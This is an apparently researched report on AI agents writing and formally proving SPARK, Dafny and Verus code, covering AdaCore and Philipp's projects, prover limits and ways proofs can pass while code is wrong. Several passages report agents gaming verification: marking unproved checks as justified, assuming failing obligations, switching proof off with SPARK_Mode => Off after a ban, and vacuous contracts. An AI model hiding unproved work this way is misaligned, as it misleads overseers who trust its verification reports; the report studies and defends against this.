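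The agent wrote requirements for the chosen service, along with tests that covered 98% of the C++ code. It then wrote about a thousand lines of SPARK. The test system ran the C++ and SPARK versions on the same data and compared their output. When the outputs differed, the agent usually changed the SPARK code to match the C++.

The translation worked, but when Aiello asked the agent to prove absence of run-time errors, it could prove almost nothing. It marked the failed checks as justified instead. Aiello then spent a couple of weeks part-time working with the agent to prove much of the code. He gives five reasons why the agent had made so little progress alone.

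The code was poorly structured for proof because its core had more than ten levels of nesting, including five nested loops. Aiello had the agent divide it into small subprograms, each with its own contract. Where a loop processed each item independently, moving the loop body into a subprogram let GNATprove check the work on one item without induction.

The agent had also copied the broad number types from the C++ code, so GNATprove had to allow for every 32-bit or 64-bit value. As with `Packet_Size`, the fix was to narrow the ranges. At Aiello's request, the agent worked out the new ranges from the requirements, the message format and the C++ code, and these made the proof possible.

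Much of the arithmetic used floating-point numbers, which are harder for the solvers than integers. Even with narrower types, the most important subprograms needed assertions about the range of most intermediate results before GNATprove could prove them at level 2.

SPARK's description of trigonometric functions was also too vague, guaranteeing only that a sine is between −1 and 1. Dividing by the sine of an angle between 30 and 90 degrees is safe because the sine is at least 0.5, but GNATprove cannot prove this from a range that includes 0. The code needed more precise bounds of this kind, so Aiello and the agent supplied them as an axiom, a contract that GNATprove accepts without proof.

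The last obstacle was a bug in the C++ code, which mishandled a sensor that was not pointing at the ground and could calculate a negative or almost infinite width for the sensor's view. The agent had copied the bug. The comparison tests could not expose it because they treated the C++ output as correct, and GNATprove could not prove the code because it really could fail. Aiello thinks a person writing the contracts would probably have noticed the problem before running the prover.

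Aiello collected the lessons in a skill, and the agent completed the proof automatically using the first draft of that skill. This is encouraging, but the skill was based on work on the same service. The instructions in the SPARK benchmark track have the same weakness.

### The rover and the notes server

Two later projects by Aiello went better. AdaCore's *MARS Rover GNC* (July 2026) describes a simulated rover that estimates its position from wheel sensors, a gyroscope and an imagined satellite navigation system. The procedure `Predict` advances the estimate 25 times a second, and `Update` corrects it when a new satellite reading arrives, about twice a second.

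The agent proved this estimator free of run-time errors in about four hours, although the estimator consists largely of the floating-point arithmetic that had caused trouble in April. Aiello first asked the agent to tighten the numeric types. It then put the hardest range calculations into about ten lemmas, which are empty procedures whose contracts express the fact to prove, because the solvers could prove each fact in isolation but not among all the other facts about the filter.

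The result holds provided that the program always calls `Predict` and `Update` with values inside certain limits, so the calling code has to be proved to stay within those limits. This condition led Aiello to try for a stronger proof.

Errors accumulate with each prediction, so no contract can guarantee that `Predict` alone will keep the estimate in bounds forever. But the program calls `Predict` only 13 times before each `Update`. As a simplified version of the argument, suppose that a value $x$ must stay between $-L$ and $L$, and that each prediction changes it by at most $\delta$. If `Update` always leaves

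$$|x| \le L - 13\delta,$$

then $x$ will still be within the limit after the next 13 predictions, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely.

The agent could formalise properties of this kind but could not prove them. The argument works for real numbers, but with floating-point numbers the bounds GNATprove could establish grew too quickly, even within one step. One attempt depended on a lemma that Aiello found to be false when he tested it with AdaCore's fuzzer. He abandoned each approach, settled for weaker contracts, and had the agent protect two unproved postconditions with run-time checks. He also came to doubt that SPARK was the right tool, because control engineers have other mathematical methods for such filters.

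AdaCore's *memcp* (2026) describes Aiello's personal project from August, a server that stores notes from an AI agent's past sessions so that the agent can find them later. Aiello already had a working Python version. An agent wrote all the SPARK code and proved it free of run-time errors in just over a week of part-time work, without assumptions or justified checks in the proof. It wrote and proved the code for text, JSON and tool calls on the first pass. Aiello concludes that agents can now write and prove ordinary SPARK code unaided.

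Aiello had to help where the program called C and Rust libraries, because GNATprove can't analyse those and assumes their contracts are correct. For example, the SQLite database library has a function that returns the number of rows changed by the last operation. The agent declared it as an ordinary SPARK function, which must always return the same result for the same input. GNATprove could then have assumed that the number never changes, and proved something false about the program. He had to explain to the agent how to declare the library's hidden state. The agent had also ignored 148 warnings, some of which pointed to such problems.

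Aiello calls the progress across the three projects breathtaking, and better models probably explain some of it. But AdaCore was also improving its skill throughout, and code that handles text and JSON is easier to prove than code full of trigonometry. The effects of these causes can't be separated using the three accounts, so the projects don't measure how quickly the models improved.

AdaCore has published its instruction files in its *skills* repository so other teams can use them. In *How to easily use AI Skills with your Ada projects*, an Ada programmer outside the company complains that agents are terrible with GNATprove's switches and write badly structured build files. The programmer found skills useful, and made them by telling the agents to read and summarise the official manuals.

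### Specifications from someone else

In October 2026, AdaCore reported a stronger result, in which AI agents wrote SPARK code for AES, SHA-256 and HMAC and proved it to the Platinum level without human guidance. HMAC uses a hash function and a secret key to show that nobody has altered a message. The agents worked from specifications that the US National Security Agency wrote in Cryptol, a language for defining cryptographic algorithms as mathematical functions.

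Philipp's agents had already proved AES and SHA-2 functionally correct, but against models the agents wrote themselves. Starting from Cryptol reduces the risk that an agent will misread a standard when writing the specification and then repeat the error in the code. The Cryptol definitions still have to be translated into SPARK contracts, and a mistake there could lead to a valid proof of the wrong algorithm. Official test vectors would expose most such mistakes in these three algorithms.

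It is fairly easy to decide what a complete contract for AES should contain, because the standard defines the exact output for every key and input. The same is true of the Burrows–Wheeler transform, which rearranges data before compression. AdaCore also reported an AI proof of functional correctness for this transform that month.

Deciding what to prove is much harder for a notes server. Aiello had trouble thinking of properties of memcp worth proving beyond the absence of run-time errors, so he checked its behaviour by running it alongside the Python version. This revealed a wrongly configured library that would have made searches much worse. The agents' strongest results may therefore depend as much on whether a good mathematical definition exists as on how difficult the code is.

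### Repairing an old proof

Ochem had an agent repair an old proof covering a set of memory operations. The repair took about an hour, and he estimated that doing it himself would take several days. He gave the agent the code, the tools, his original blog post and a few high-level hints.

Ochem then asked the agent to make the proof easier for the solvers. The agent reduced the required proof level from 4 to 2 and the required time limit per check from 600 seconds to 120. An easier proof may be less likely to fail after a prover update, though Ochem did not test this.

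AdaCore now promotes the combination of AI and SPARK as GNAT Foundry. According to AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* (November 2026), GNAT Foundry pairs AI code generation with formal proof and requirements, and "proves every line". That phrase leaves unclear what is proved about each line. A program proved to Silver, such as memcp, can still depend on a good deal of code that GNATprove never analyses.

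### Missing comparisons

None of the accounts by Philipp, Aiello and Ochem includes a control group. To find out how much SPARK contributed, a team could have the same agent implement the same standards twice, once with GNATprove and once with only a compiler and tests, and count the defects in each version. A third version could use Lean. Philipp's one comparison with a human developer covers a single post-quantum scheme. AdaCore offers only Aiello's impression that he worked much faster on OpenUxAS than he would have alone.

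Independent teams have not repeated the projects. Philipp published his source code, proof files and skills, so anyone with suitable versions of the tools can check that GNATprove accepts the proofs. That would confirm the result, but another supervisor repeating the project might need to give the agent more hints or might miss an evasion that Philipp caught.

The number of failed attempts is also unknown. Philipp reports that the agents completed every module they tried, and that the only task he abandoned was a brief attempt to have an agent prove P ≠ NP. He doesn't report how many proof attempts failed or how many designs the agents discarded. Aiello is unusually open about what went wrong with OpenUxAS and the rover, but AdaCore chooses which projects to publish, so we can't tell from a few detailed accounts how often its agents fail.

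## What can the automated provers not prove, and what fills the gap?

SMT solvers fail to prove some true formulas, usually because the formula multiplies variables, or because the proof needs induction or depends on substituting the right values into a general statement. A programmer or an agent can often help by writing a lemma in SPARK. If that fails, they can turn to a proof assistant to prove the formula. SPARK does not generate formulas to prove for some properties, such as how long a program takes to run.

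### Multiplying two variables

The overflow obligation for the binary search is linear: it adds variables but multiplies them only by constants. Solvers have complete methods for linear arithmetic on whole numbers, but Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no method can settle every formula that multiplies one variable by another. Ada's limits on the size of numbers leave a finite number of cases, but far too many to try. For such formulas, solvers therefore apply rules that often work but sometimes fail.

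Suppose that a progress bar is $w$ pixels wide and that a program has finished $d$ of $t$ tasks. The filled part should never be wider than the bar:

$$0 \le w \;\wedge\; 0 \le d \le t \;\wedge\; t > 0 \;\to\; \lfloor w d / t \rfloor \le w$$

Proving this by hand takes two steps. Since $d \le t$, we have $wd \le wt$, and dividing both sides by $t$ gives the result. A solver that treats $wd$ and $wt$ as unrelated unknowns will not find the first step. Solvers have rules for finding such steps and may well prove this formula, but AdaCore warns that they can fail even on simple checks involving multiplication, division, remainders or powers. They are also imprecise about floating-point numbers, particularly after many operations, which helps explain the trouble with the rover's position estimator.

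AdaCore supplies a library of lemmas for this kind of arithmetic. The programmer calls a lemma like a procedure, just before the line that needs it, and GNATprove can then use its postcondition. AdaCore's *Manual Proof Examples* recommends lemma calls for arithmetic, ghost code for harder properties of data structures, and a handwritten Coq (now Rocq) proof for anything beyond that.

### Choosing which values to try

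The precondition of the binary search is a statement about every pair of positions in the table. A solver can't substitute every pair, so most solvers choose which ones to substitute by matching patterns. The solver gives the general statement a pattern such as `T (I)`, called a trigger. When it finds an expression of that shape elsewhere in the problem, it substitutes the matching value into the statement.

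This works well for `Search`. When `T (Mid)` is less than `Key`, the solver has to show that an earlier entry `T (I)` is also less than `Key`. Both `T (I)` and `T (Mid)` appear in the problem, so the solver tries that pair and obtains the fact it needs, `T (I) <= T (Mid)`.

If the expression needed to match a trigger never appears, the solver may never try the right values. An assertion that merely mentions the expression can then make the proof succeed. If a trigger matches too many expressions, the solver generates thousands of useless facts and runs out of time. This is one reason the rover's lemmas were easier to prove in isolation.

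Verus users meet the same problem when they compare sequences. The Verus documentation explains that Z3 doesn't test every pair of expressions for equality, because there are too many pairs and each test takes a lot of computation. A failing proof may therefore succeed once the programmer asserts that two particular sequences are equal, since the assertion makes Z3 prove the equality and then use it. Verus' *Checklist* for failed proofs gives separate advice for triggers, for nonlinear arithmetic and for operations on individual bits, which have their own solver.

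Sometimes a different prover can complete the proof. In one example from AdaCore, GNATprove left a postcondition about arrays unproved. E, a prover that specialises in general logical statements, proved it in 0.02 seconds. GNATprove couldn't call E, so the programmer had to run E through Why3.

### A table sorted neighbour by neighbour

`Sorted`, the precondition of `Search`, compares every pair of entries. Many programmers would compare only neighbours:

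```ada
function Neighbours_Sorted (T : Table) return Boolean is
  (for all I in T'Range =>
     (if I > T'First then T (I - 1) <= T (I)))
with Ghost;
```

This version is shorter, and it runs much faster because it makes one comparison per entry instead of one per pair. A sorting procedure in an AdaCore blog post has this kind of postcondition.

The two definitions are equivalent, but a program that sorts a table with such a procedure and then calls `Search` will probably fail to verify. GNATprove has to prove that the table satisfies `Sorted`, but it can assume only that each entry is no larger than the next.

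To look for a counterexample, the solver supposes that there are two positions, I before J, with `T (I) > T (J)`. If J is I + 1, the neighbour rule rules this out immediately. If J is I + 2, the solver needs the rule twice:

$$T(I) \le T(I+1) \le T(I+2)$$

If J is 1,000 places further on, the solver must apply the rule 1,000 times. But J can be any distance away, so no fixed number of steps covers every case. Each use of the rule introduces the next entry, which triggers the rule again, so the solver can keep going without ever reaching an arbitrary J.

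Induction replaces this endless chain with two steps. For a fixed I, the claim holds for J = I + 1 by the neighbour rule. If it holds for some J, then $T(I) \le T(J)$, and the rule gives $T(J) \le T(J+1)$, so the claim also holds for J + 1. Together, these steps prove the claim for every position after I.

A solver can check either step easily, but it lacks a way to decide to use induction and to choose the statement to prove by it. There are infinitely many candidates, and the right one is often more general than the goal, as with the running sum in the Lean example. AdaCore's *GNATprove Tips and Tricks* (2016) notes that CVC4 and Z3 can occasionally prove the two definitions of sortedness equivalent, but that their support for induction is very limited and they usually fail.

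### Supplying the induction as ghost code

The programmer can write the induction as a lemma, which in SPARK is an ordinary ghost procedure that changes nothing. Its precondition is what the lemma assumes, and its postcondition is what it proves:

```ada
procedure Lemma_Sorted (T : Table) with
  Ghost,
  Global => null,
  Pre    => Neighbours_Sorted (T),
  Post   => Sorted (T);

procedure Lemma_Sorted (T : Table) is
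begin
   for K in T'Range loop
      pragma Loop_Invariant
        (for all I in T'First .. K =>
           (for all J in T'First .. K =>
              (if I < J then T (I) <= T (J))));
   end loop;
end Lemma_Sorted;
```

The loop contains only its invariant, which is that the table is sorted up to position K. The invariant holds on the first pass because it covers only one entry. On each later pass, the only new pairs to check are those that end at K. Every earlier entry is at most `T (K - 1)` by the invariant from the previous pass, and `T (K - 1)` is at most `T (K)` by the neighbour rule. When the loop ends, K is at the end of the table, so the invariant is the same as `Sorted`.

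GNATprove always checks loops by induction, so writing a loop is a way of requesting one. The program then calls the lemma between the sort and the search:

```ada
Sort (T);
Lemma_Sorted (T);
Position := Search (T, Key);
```

The lemma bridges the gap between the postcondition of `Sort` and the precondition of `Search`.

A lemma can also call itself. A University of Maryland course on Dafny uses such a lemma to prove that the numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2. The lemma does nothing when n is 0, and otherwise it calls itself for n − 1. The verifier handles that call like any other, so it assumes the formula for n − 1 and only has to check that adding n gives the formula for n. It must also check that the calls eventually stop, because otherwise the lemma could call itself with the same n and assume what it was supposed to prove.

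Even facts that seem obvious often require such lemmas. In an AdaCore tutorial, a program keeps an array of counters, and GNATprove can't prove that their sum starts at zero or that adding 1 to one counter raises the sum by 1. Each fact needs its own lemma. In another AdaCore example, a procedure swaps two entries of an array. To prove that each value still occurs the same number of times, the programmer writes a loop over the possible values and, inside it, calls a lemma about changing one entry. The loop invariant is again the induction hypothesis.

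AdaCore added the sortedness lemma to its library in 2016 so that programmers wouldn't each have to prove it. Its engineers proved the lemma in Coq for particular types and excluded the library's code from GNATprove's analysis, because users would otherwise have needed to install Coq. For other types, the engineers rely on an informal argument that the proof doesn't depend on a type's size or bounds.

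Besides lemmas, NVIDIA's *Unit Implementation* guidelines suggest resolving an unproved check by giving the solvers more steps, adding assertions, strengthening the precondition or weakening the postcondition. A programmer may change the contract only if every caller can still satisfy the precondition and the postcondition is still enough for all of them. Weakening a postcondition is also a quick way to make a proof pass, so an agent can abuse it. That makes Philipp's order of repairs safer, since it begins with tighter types and more informative postconditions.

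### Two proofs that needed Isabelle

The solvers could prove almost all of the obligations in Philipp's collection. Philipp reports two exceptions, a lemma about byte positions in ML-KEM and a fact about rearranging bits in AES.

He doesn't print the ML-KEM lemma, but the standard suggests why it might be hard. ML-KEM packs numbers into bytes using $b$ bits for each number, and $b$ varies. Bit $j$ of number $i$ goes into byte

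$$\left\lfloor \frac{b\,i + j}{8} \right\rfloor,$$

which multiplies two variables, divides and rounds down. A proof about which byte holds which bit can easily run into the limits of nonlinear arithmetic.

The AES fact concerns transposing a block of 64 bits, arranged in eight rows of eight, so that bit $j$ of row $i$ becomes bit $i$ of row $j$. AES implementations that avoid timing leaks often rearrange data this way so that they can process many bytes at once with simple logical operations and no secret-dependent table lookups. Fast code moves groups of bits with shifts and masks, and the proof has to show that every bit ends up in the right place. Testing all $2^{64}$ possible blocks is impractical.

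For both facts, the solvers' output showed only that the obligation was unproved, which gave the agent little help. Philipp therefore moved both proofs to Isabelle, where the agent could build a proof in steps and the kernel would check each step. He had the agent write a second skill from a summary of Isabelle and how to express Why3's obligations in it. The agent then wrote both proofs.

This is a good sign for teams worried about getting stuck on a hard obligation, though it rests on only two proofs. The number is also small partly because, for ML-KEM, Philipp asked the agents to prove only the absence of run-time errors. Proving that the code computes the right keys would probably have produced many more obligations that the solvers couldn't handle.

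SPARK users were sending proof obligations to proof assistants long before AI agents could help. In the older version of SPARK described in the Isabelle documentation, an automatic tool called the Simplifier proved the obligations it could, and an expert proved the rest interactively. An agent that can write Isabelle proofs could make this last resort practical for teams without such an expert.

### Properties outside GNATprove's reach

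GNATprove can't analyse C or machine code, so it assumes that a C library meets its contract. To prove properties of the library itself, a team must rewrite it in SPARK, annotate it for a C verifier such as Frama-C, or use a proof assistant. The machine-code proofs of 123 libraries and the Lean copy of CPython both used proof assistants. Rewriting software that already works is a large job, and the new version may behave differently.

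Proof assistants are also the better choice for deep mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Working largely autonomously for 11 days, Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. SPARK contracts are poorly suited to this work because they describe what a program does with its data and have no library of mathematics comparable to Lean's.

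Few programs depend on very deep mathematics, but some depend on theorems that are awkward to express as contracts. For example, GNATprove can show that an elliptic-curve routine follows its formulas, but people have used proof assistants to prove the algebraic theorem that those formulas define a consistent form of addition.

Proofs about programming languages are another example. Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Lean to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for smart contracts. A borrow checker enforces rules about references to memory, much like SPARK's rules for pointers. The proof has to cover every program the checker accepts, whereas GNATprove examines one program at a time. According to the Lean project, Sergey's proof has 39,000 lines and took 27 working days with Claude's help, compared with an estimated five or six months without AI. Claude repaired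 proofs and handled routine cases, while Sergey had to supply the new ideas. One of these, about how to reason across function calls, took two days.

Protocol security also needs more than contracts on individual subprograms. A protocol is secure if an attacker who can intercept, alter and replay messages still can't learn the secret or impersonate a participant. GNATprove could prove that every procedure on both sides meets its contract even if the protocol is insecure. Philipp suggests adding Tamarin, a protocol verifier, to the checks his agents must pass. Tamarin would analyse the secrecy and authentication goals of IKEv2 and TLS, though someone would still have to ensure that the Tamarin model matched the SPARK code.

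GNATprove can't prove how long code takes to run, because a postcondition describes only the result. Philipp tests timing with TIMECOP and dudect, and considers a machine-checked proof of constant-time behaviour a worthwhile extension. A proof assistant could prove such behaviour only if its model of the processor included the relevant timing.

### Combining contracts with proof assistants

Proof assistants have adopted much of the automation that makes SPARK convenient. Lean has `omega`, and Isabelle's Sledgehammer passes goals to external provers, including SMT solvers. If one of them succeeds, Isabelle tries to rebuild the proof in a form its kernel can check. Whoever writes the proof still chooses the lemmas and inductions but no longer has to spell out every small step.

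Contracts can also be combined with handwritten proofs. Anneal, a tool designed for AI agents, lets a developer put Lean specifications in the comments of a Rust program. It is meant for Rust's "unsafe" code, where the compiler can't guarantee that memory accesses are valid. Programmers have traditionally explained in prose why these accesses are valid. With Anneal, each operation gets a precondition and a postcondition, as in SPARK, and Lean checks the proof. If Lean can't inspect an operation, the developer can declare its contract as an axiom. The Lean project reports that Antigravity, Google's coding agent, has used Anneal to write unsafe Rust and prove it sound.

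Anthropic and Theorem used both methods in their October 2026 study. For existing libraries, Claude wrote Rocq proofs about machine code. For a new interpreter for part of Python, the team used Rust with Verus contracts. The interpreter had no existing code to preserve, so Claude could write it in a form that suited the solver.

The interpreter also shows how testing complements contracts. Python has no complete formal definition, so the team needed a specification of how the chosen part of the language behaves. Verus can prove that the interpreter meets this specification, but not that real Python does. To check this, the team ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs in both the new interpreter and CPython. OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95% of cases and that the differences (which would be roughly 850 programs) were known edge cases.

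The team also planted bugs to compare proof with random testing. Proof caught seven, and random testing missed five of those. Proof was likely to do well, because a bug that makes the code violate its specification leaves at least one proof obligation false. The five that testing missed are more informative. However, seven bugs are too few for a reliable rate, and planted bugs may differ from the ones agents introduce by accident. If the mistake had been in the specification, the proof could have succeeded anyway, and only the comparison with CPython could have exposed it.

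## How can a program pass the prover and still be wrong?

GNATprove checks code against its contracts. A wrong program can therefore pass if a contract misstates the standard, omits a property that matters, or rules nothing out. It can also pass if an agent switches off the check that would fail. Philipp encountered most of these problems while building his collection.

### Misreading the standard

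FrodoKEM, one of the post-quantum schemes in the collection, encodes a secret message in a table of 64 numbers. Each number holds two, three or four bits of the message, depending on the parameter set. The agent's encoder always used two. GNATprove proved the encoder free of run-time errors, and the encoder passed the official test vectors for the smallest parameter set, where two bits is correct. The mistake showed up only when the encoder was tested with the vectors for the larger sets.

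Philipp classes this as a correct proof of a wrong specification, because the agent misread the standard and wrote code to match. But the proof didn't cover what the encoder computes. If the same agent had written a postcondition for the encoding, it might well have required two bits there too, and the proof would still have succeeded.

People have made a clearer mistake of this kind. The company Cryspen develops libcrux, a cryptographic library in Rust, and verifies parts of it against specifications in F*. One specification covers a step of ML-KEM called decompression, which converts a $d$-bit number $x$ into a number below 3,329. The standard's formula is:

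$$\mathrm{Decompress}_d(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{3329\,x + 2^{d-1}}{2^d} \right\rfloor$$

Adding $2^{d-1}$, half the divisor, makes the division round to the nearest whole number. The F* specification instead added 1,664, the right constant for compression, the opposite operation. With $d = 1$, decompressing 0 gave 832 rather than 0. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reported the error during a public dispute between the two companies, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

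Cryspen's Rust code used the correct formula, but the specification did not. A proof that the code matched the specification would have failed and exposed the error, but the project's build settings made F* accept the relevant proofs without checking them. The mistake went unnoticed for 18 months. An agent could make such a mistake more harmful by writing code to fit the wrong formula and then proving that the code matches the specification.

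The usual remedy is for people to supply the contracts. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), people supplied the contracts for a library's public functions, and an agent wrote the internal specifications and proofs. This prevents an agent from changing what it has to prove, but people also make mistakes. Cryspen's chief research scientist, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, wrote the faulty decompression formula. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), he says that he and his colleagues twice found errors in the specifications of HACL*, an older verified library. They had to change the code as well as the proofs, which suggests that the verified code contained the same errors.

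Test vectors can catch many of these errors if the team also runs them on the specification. This is often practical in SPARK because ghost code can run, so a team can check the ghost model's outputs on the official examples before asking an agent to prove code against it. The vectors must cover every parameter set, as the FrodoKEM case shows, and they still test only a sample of inputs. Philipp would like standards bodies to publish machine-readable specifications, as the NSA did with the Cryptol definitions that AdaCore's agents used.

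### Leaving a property out

In SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, both sides derive their encryption keys by hashing four values. These are a shared secret $K$, a hash $H$ of the messages exchanged so far, a letter $X$ that identifies the key's purpose, and a session identifier. The agent swapped two of them:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Standard:}\quad & \mathrm{HASH}(K \,\|\, H \,\|\, X \,\|\, \mathit{session\_id}) \\
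\text{Agent:}\quad & \mathrm{HASH}(K \,\|\, X \,\|\, H \,\|\, \mathit{session\_id})
\end{aligned}
$$

The symbol $\|$ joins values end to end. The agent's version never overflows or reads outside an array, so GNATprove proved every obligation. The opening handshake with OpenSSH appeared to work because it relies on $H$ and doesn't use the derived keys. But the first encrypted packet failed to decrypt correctly.

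If the agent had tested its client only against its own server, both would have derived the same wrong keys and the test would have passed. Testing against OpenSSH exposed the error because its programmers had read the standard independently.

If a postcondition had specified the right order for the four values, the proof would have failed. But somebody has to think of writing that postcondition, and GNATprove can't warn that a contract is missing a requirement. Testing and review are therefore the main ways to catch a missing requirement.

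Tests against independent software can also miss errors, because they cover only the messages that the two programs happen to exchange. A server that accepts any password will work perfectly with an OpenSSH client that sends the right one. Philipp suggests having several agents implement the same standard separately and comparing the results. This is cheap now, but models trained on similar text may misread the same sentence in the same way. He thinks cheap agents finally make it possible to measure the extent of these shared mistakes.

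### Right answers at the wrong speed

A timing leak can survive even a complete contract. Suppose that a server uses this function to compare a 16-byte authentication tag with the correct one:

```ada
type Tag is array (1 .. 16) of Interfaces.Unsigned_8;

function Same_Tag (A, B : Tag) return Boolean with
  Post => Same_Tag'Result = (A = B);

function Same_Tag (A, B : Tag) return Boolean is
begin
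   for I in Tag'Range loop
      if A (I) /= B (I) then
         return False;
      end if;
      pragma Loop_Invariant (for all J in 1 .. I => A (J) = B (J));
   end loop;
   return True;
end Same_Tag;
```

The contract is complete and the code meets it. But the function stops at the first wrong byte, so a guess whose first byte is right takes slightly longer to reject. An attacker who can measure the difference can find the tag one byte at a time, in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, although there are $2^{128}$ possible tags. A safe version checks all 16 bytes even after finding a wrong one. It satisfies the same contract, so GNATprove can't distinguish the two versions.

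Philipp's two timing tools are TIMECOP and dudect. TIMECOP marks secret data in memory and reports any branch or memory address that depends on it. Dudect runs the code many times on two classes of input and tests statistically whether the times differ. Both can miss a leak on a path that the tests never take.

The results also apply only to the compiled program that the tools examined. Bhargavan warns that compilers sometimes turn code written to run in constant time into code that branches on a secret, and Cryspen doesn't guarantee that libcrux's compiled code is free of such leaks. A team should repeat the timing tests whenever it changes the compiler or compiler settings, even if the source code and proofs stay the same.

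### Contracts that rule nothing out

A contract can be true, relevant in appearance and useless:

```ada
function Largest (T : Table) return Integer with
  Pre  => T'Length > 0,
  Post => Largest'Result in Integer'First .. Integer'Last;
```

Every `Integer` lies in that range, so any body that finishes without a run-time error satisfies the contract, including one that returns 0.

A contradictory precondition is worse:

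```ada
function Quotient (A, B : Integer) return Integer is
  (A / B)
with
  Pre  => B < 0 and B > 0,
  Post => Quotient'Result = 42;
```

The programmer wanted to exclude zero but wrote `and` instead of `or`. The obligations for the division and the postcondition are then:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\forall B.\quad & (B < 0 \wedge B > 0) \to B \neq 0 \\
\forall A, B.\quad & (B < 0 \wedge B > 0) \to A / B = 42
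\end{aligned}
$$

If a division function's precondition requires a number to be both negative and positive, no input can satisfy it. GNATprove can then give what logicians call a vacuous proof that every quotient is 42, because an implication with a false premise is true.

In SPARK, GNATprove reveals the mistake when other analysed code calls the function, because it has to prove the precondition at the call and can't. A single test that calls the function with run-time contract checks enabled also fails. The contradiction is more likely to go unnoticed in a library function that only code outside SPARK will call. Developers can check for one by putting `pragma Assert (False)` at the start of the body. If GNATprove proves the assertion, the assumptions at that point contradict each other.

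*Static coverage in deductive software verification* calls this trick the most common way to detect vacuous proofs, and presents a broader technique for Dafny that also looks for code the specification doesn't constrain. Engineers who verify models of hardware and software have worried about vacuity for longer. *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces the first efficient detection procedure to 2001 and notes that commercial model checkers now routinely check for vacuity.

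### How often "verified" means very little

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how much AI-written Dafny proofs establish. They rebuilt a system that Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula published in 2025, which writes a program in Dafny, verifies it and translates it to Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of programming exercises, ten times per problem. For each program that Dafny accepted, they checked whether it had any postcondition, and whether a postcondition used a definition from the separate specification file:

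| Exercises | Programs accepted by Dafny | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs whose postcondition uses the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

The last column makes the results look worse than they are. A postcondition that directly requires the result to be twice the input is meaningful, but it fails this test because it doesn't refer to the specification file. The researchers acknowledge this. The middle column is better evidence. About nine in ten accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved that these programs terminate and avoid certain errors, but it had proved nothing general about their answers.

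The prompt probably explains much of this. Its example had no postcondition and gave the expected answers as `expect` statements, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. Claude followed the example, so the experiment doesn't show that Claude writes empty contracts when asked for full ones. Most of the programs were also right, although their proofs didn't establish that. On HumanEval, 92.6% of all attempts passed the original tests.

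The second experiment used VCG, which the researchers built and Emergence AI promotes. VCG rejects any proof whose postconditions don't use the specification. Emergence AI's *VCG* explains that the company added this rule after an audit found that about 27% of accepted components broke it. VCG was tested on two sets of Rust exercises. Among programs in which every component had a proof accepted under this rule, 124 of 1,080 (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one set and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed on the other. Some failures may come from the translation to Rust or faulty tests, so these rates are only a rough measure of bad specifications.

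Vempaty and colleagues then checked the contracts of the 1,316 programs on the second set that had passed the hidden tests. They compared each precondition with the intended one, and turned each postcondition into a small program to see whether it accepted correct outputs and rejected incorrect ones. Only 535 programs, or 41%, passed all the checks. The other 781 had accepted proofs and passed the hidden tests, but their contracts did not match the requirements.

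### Trying to fool the contract

SPARK contracts can run, so a SPARK team can test them in a similar way without translating anything. The team writes deliberately wrong bodies and checks that the contract rejects them. A version of `Search` that always returns 0 violates its postcondition whenever the key is in the table. A version of `Largest` that always returns 0 meets the useless contract above, which shows that the contract is too weak.

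Running a wrong body tests its postcondition better than only trying to prove the body. GNATprove may fail to prove a wrong body merely because an invariant no longer fits, so a failed proof is not evidence that the postcondition is strong. If the postcondition evaluates to false on a particular wrong output, that shows conclusively that it rejects that output.

This method finds only the weaknesses that someone thought to probe. A contract that rejects the answer 0 may still allow a subtler error. Tests with sample inputs and outputs have the same limit, as *VerusEval* (2026) points out for Verus contracts. Mutation testing extends the search by automatically making many small changes to the code, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and checking that something catches each one.

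*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) shows why the agent's own tests are not enough. Claude agents wrote and verified programs that check the output of automatic solvers. One parser passed all its tests, but so did three deliberately unsound versions of it. Another check compared no files because it looked for the wrong file names. The agent combining the work noticed this error and reported it.

The SPARK benchmark track guards against a similar accident. *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark* describes a control that submits wrong bodies and confirms that the system rejects them. The track also fails any run in which GNATprove generated no checks, a mistake the programmer once made.

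### Silencing the prover

SPARK has several features that let a program pass without a complete proof. Each has a legitimate use:

| Feature | Effect | Legitimate use |
|---|---|---|
| `pragma Assume` | GNATprove accepts a condition without proof and relies on it afterwards | A fact about the world outside the program |
| `SPARK_Mode => Off` | GNATprove doesn't analyse the code | Code that SPARK can't handle, such as network sockets |
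| `pragma Annotate` with `False_Positive` | GNATprove treats a failed check as justified | A check that a person has confirmed can't fail |

GCC's *Pragma Assume* gives the example of assuming that a certain integer type has at least 64 bits, which depends on the compiler and machine. Agents have used all three features to remove checks they couldn't prove. In Philipp's collection, the agent that assumed its failing obligations was working on the first version of ML-KEM, and a human reviewer noticed. Philipp added a rule against this to the agent's instructions. The agent stopped misusing `pragma Assume` but later excluded code from proof in many places with `SPARK_Mode => Off`, which he couldn't forbid because the network code needs it. On OpenUxAS, Aiello's agent used `pragma Annotate`.

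A false assumption does the most damage, because it can make everything after it provable. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) demonstrates this with Ed25519 signatures. The algorithm requires a program to clear the top bit of a secret number. Kobeissi's Rust code sets the bit instead, and the next line assumes that it is clear. This assumption contradicts the code, so the prover can derive any later postcondition in the function. The signatures still pass ordinary tests because the mathematics also works with the wrong number.

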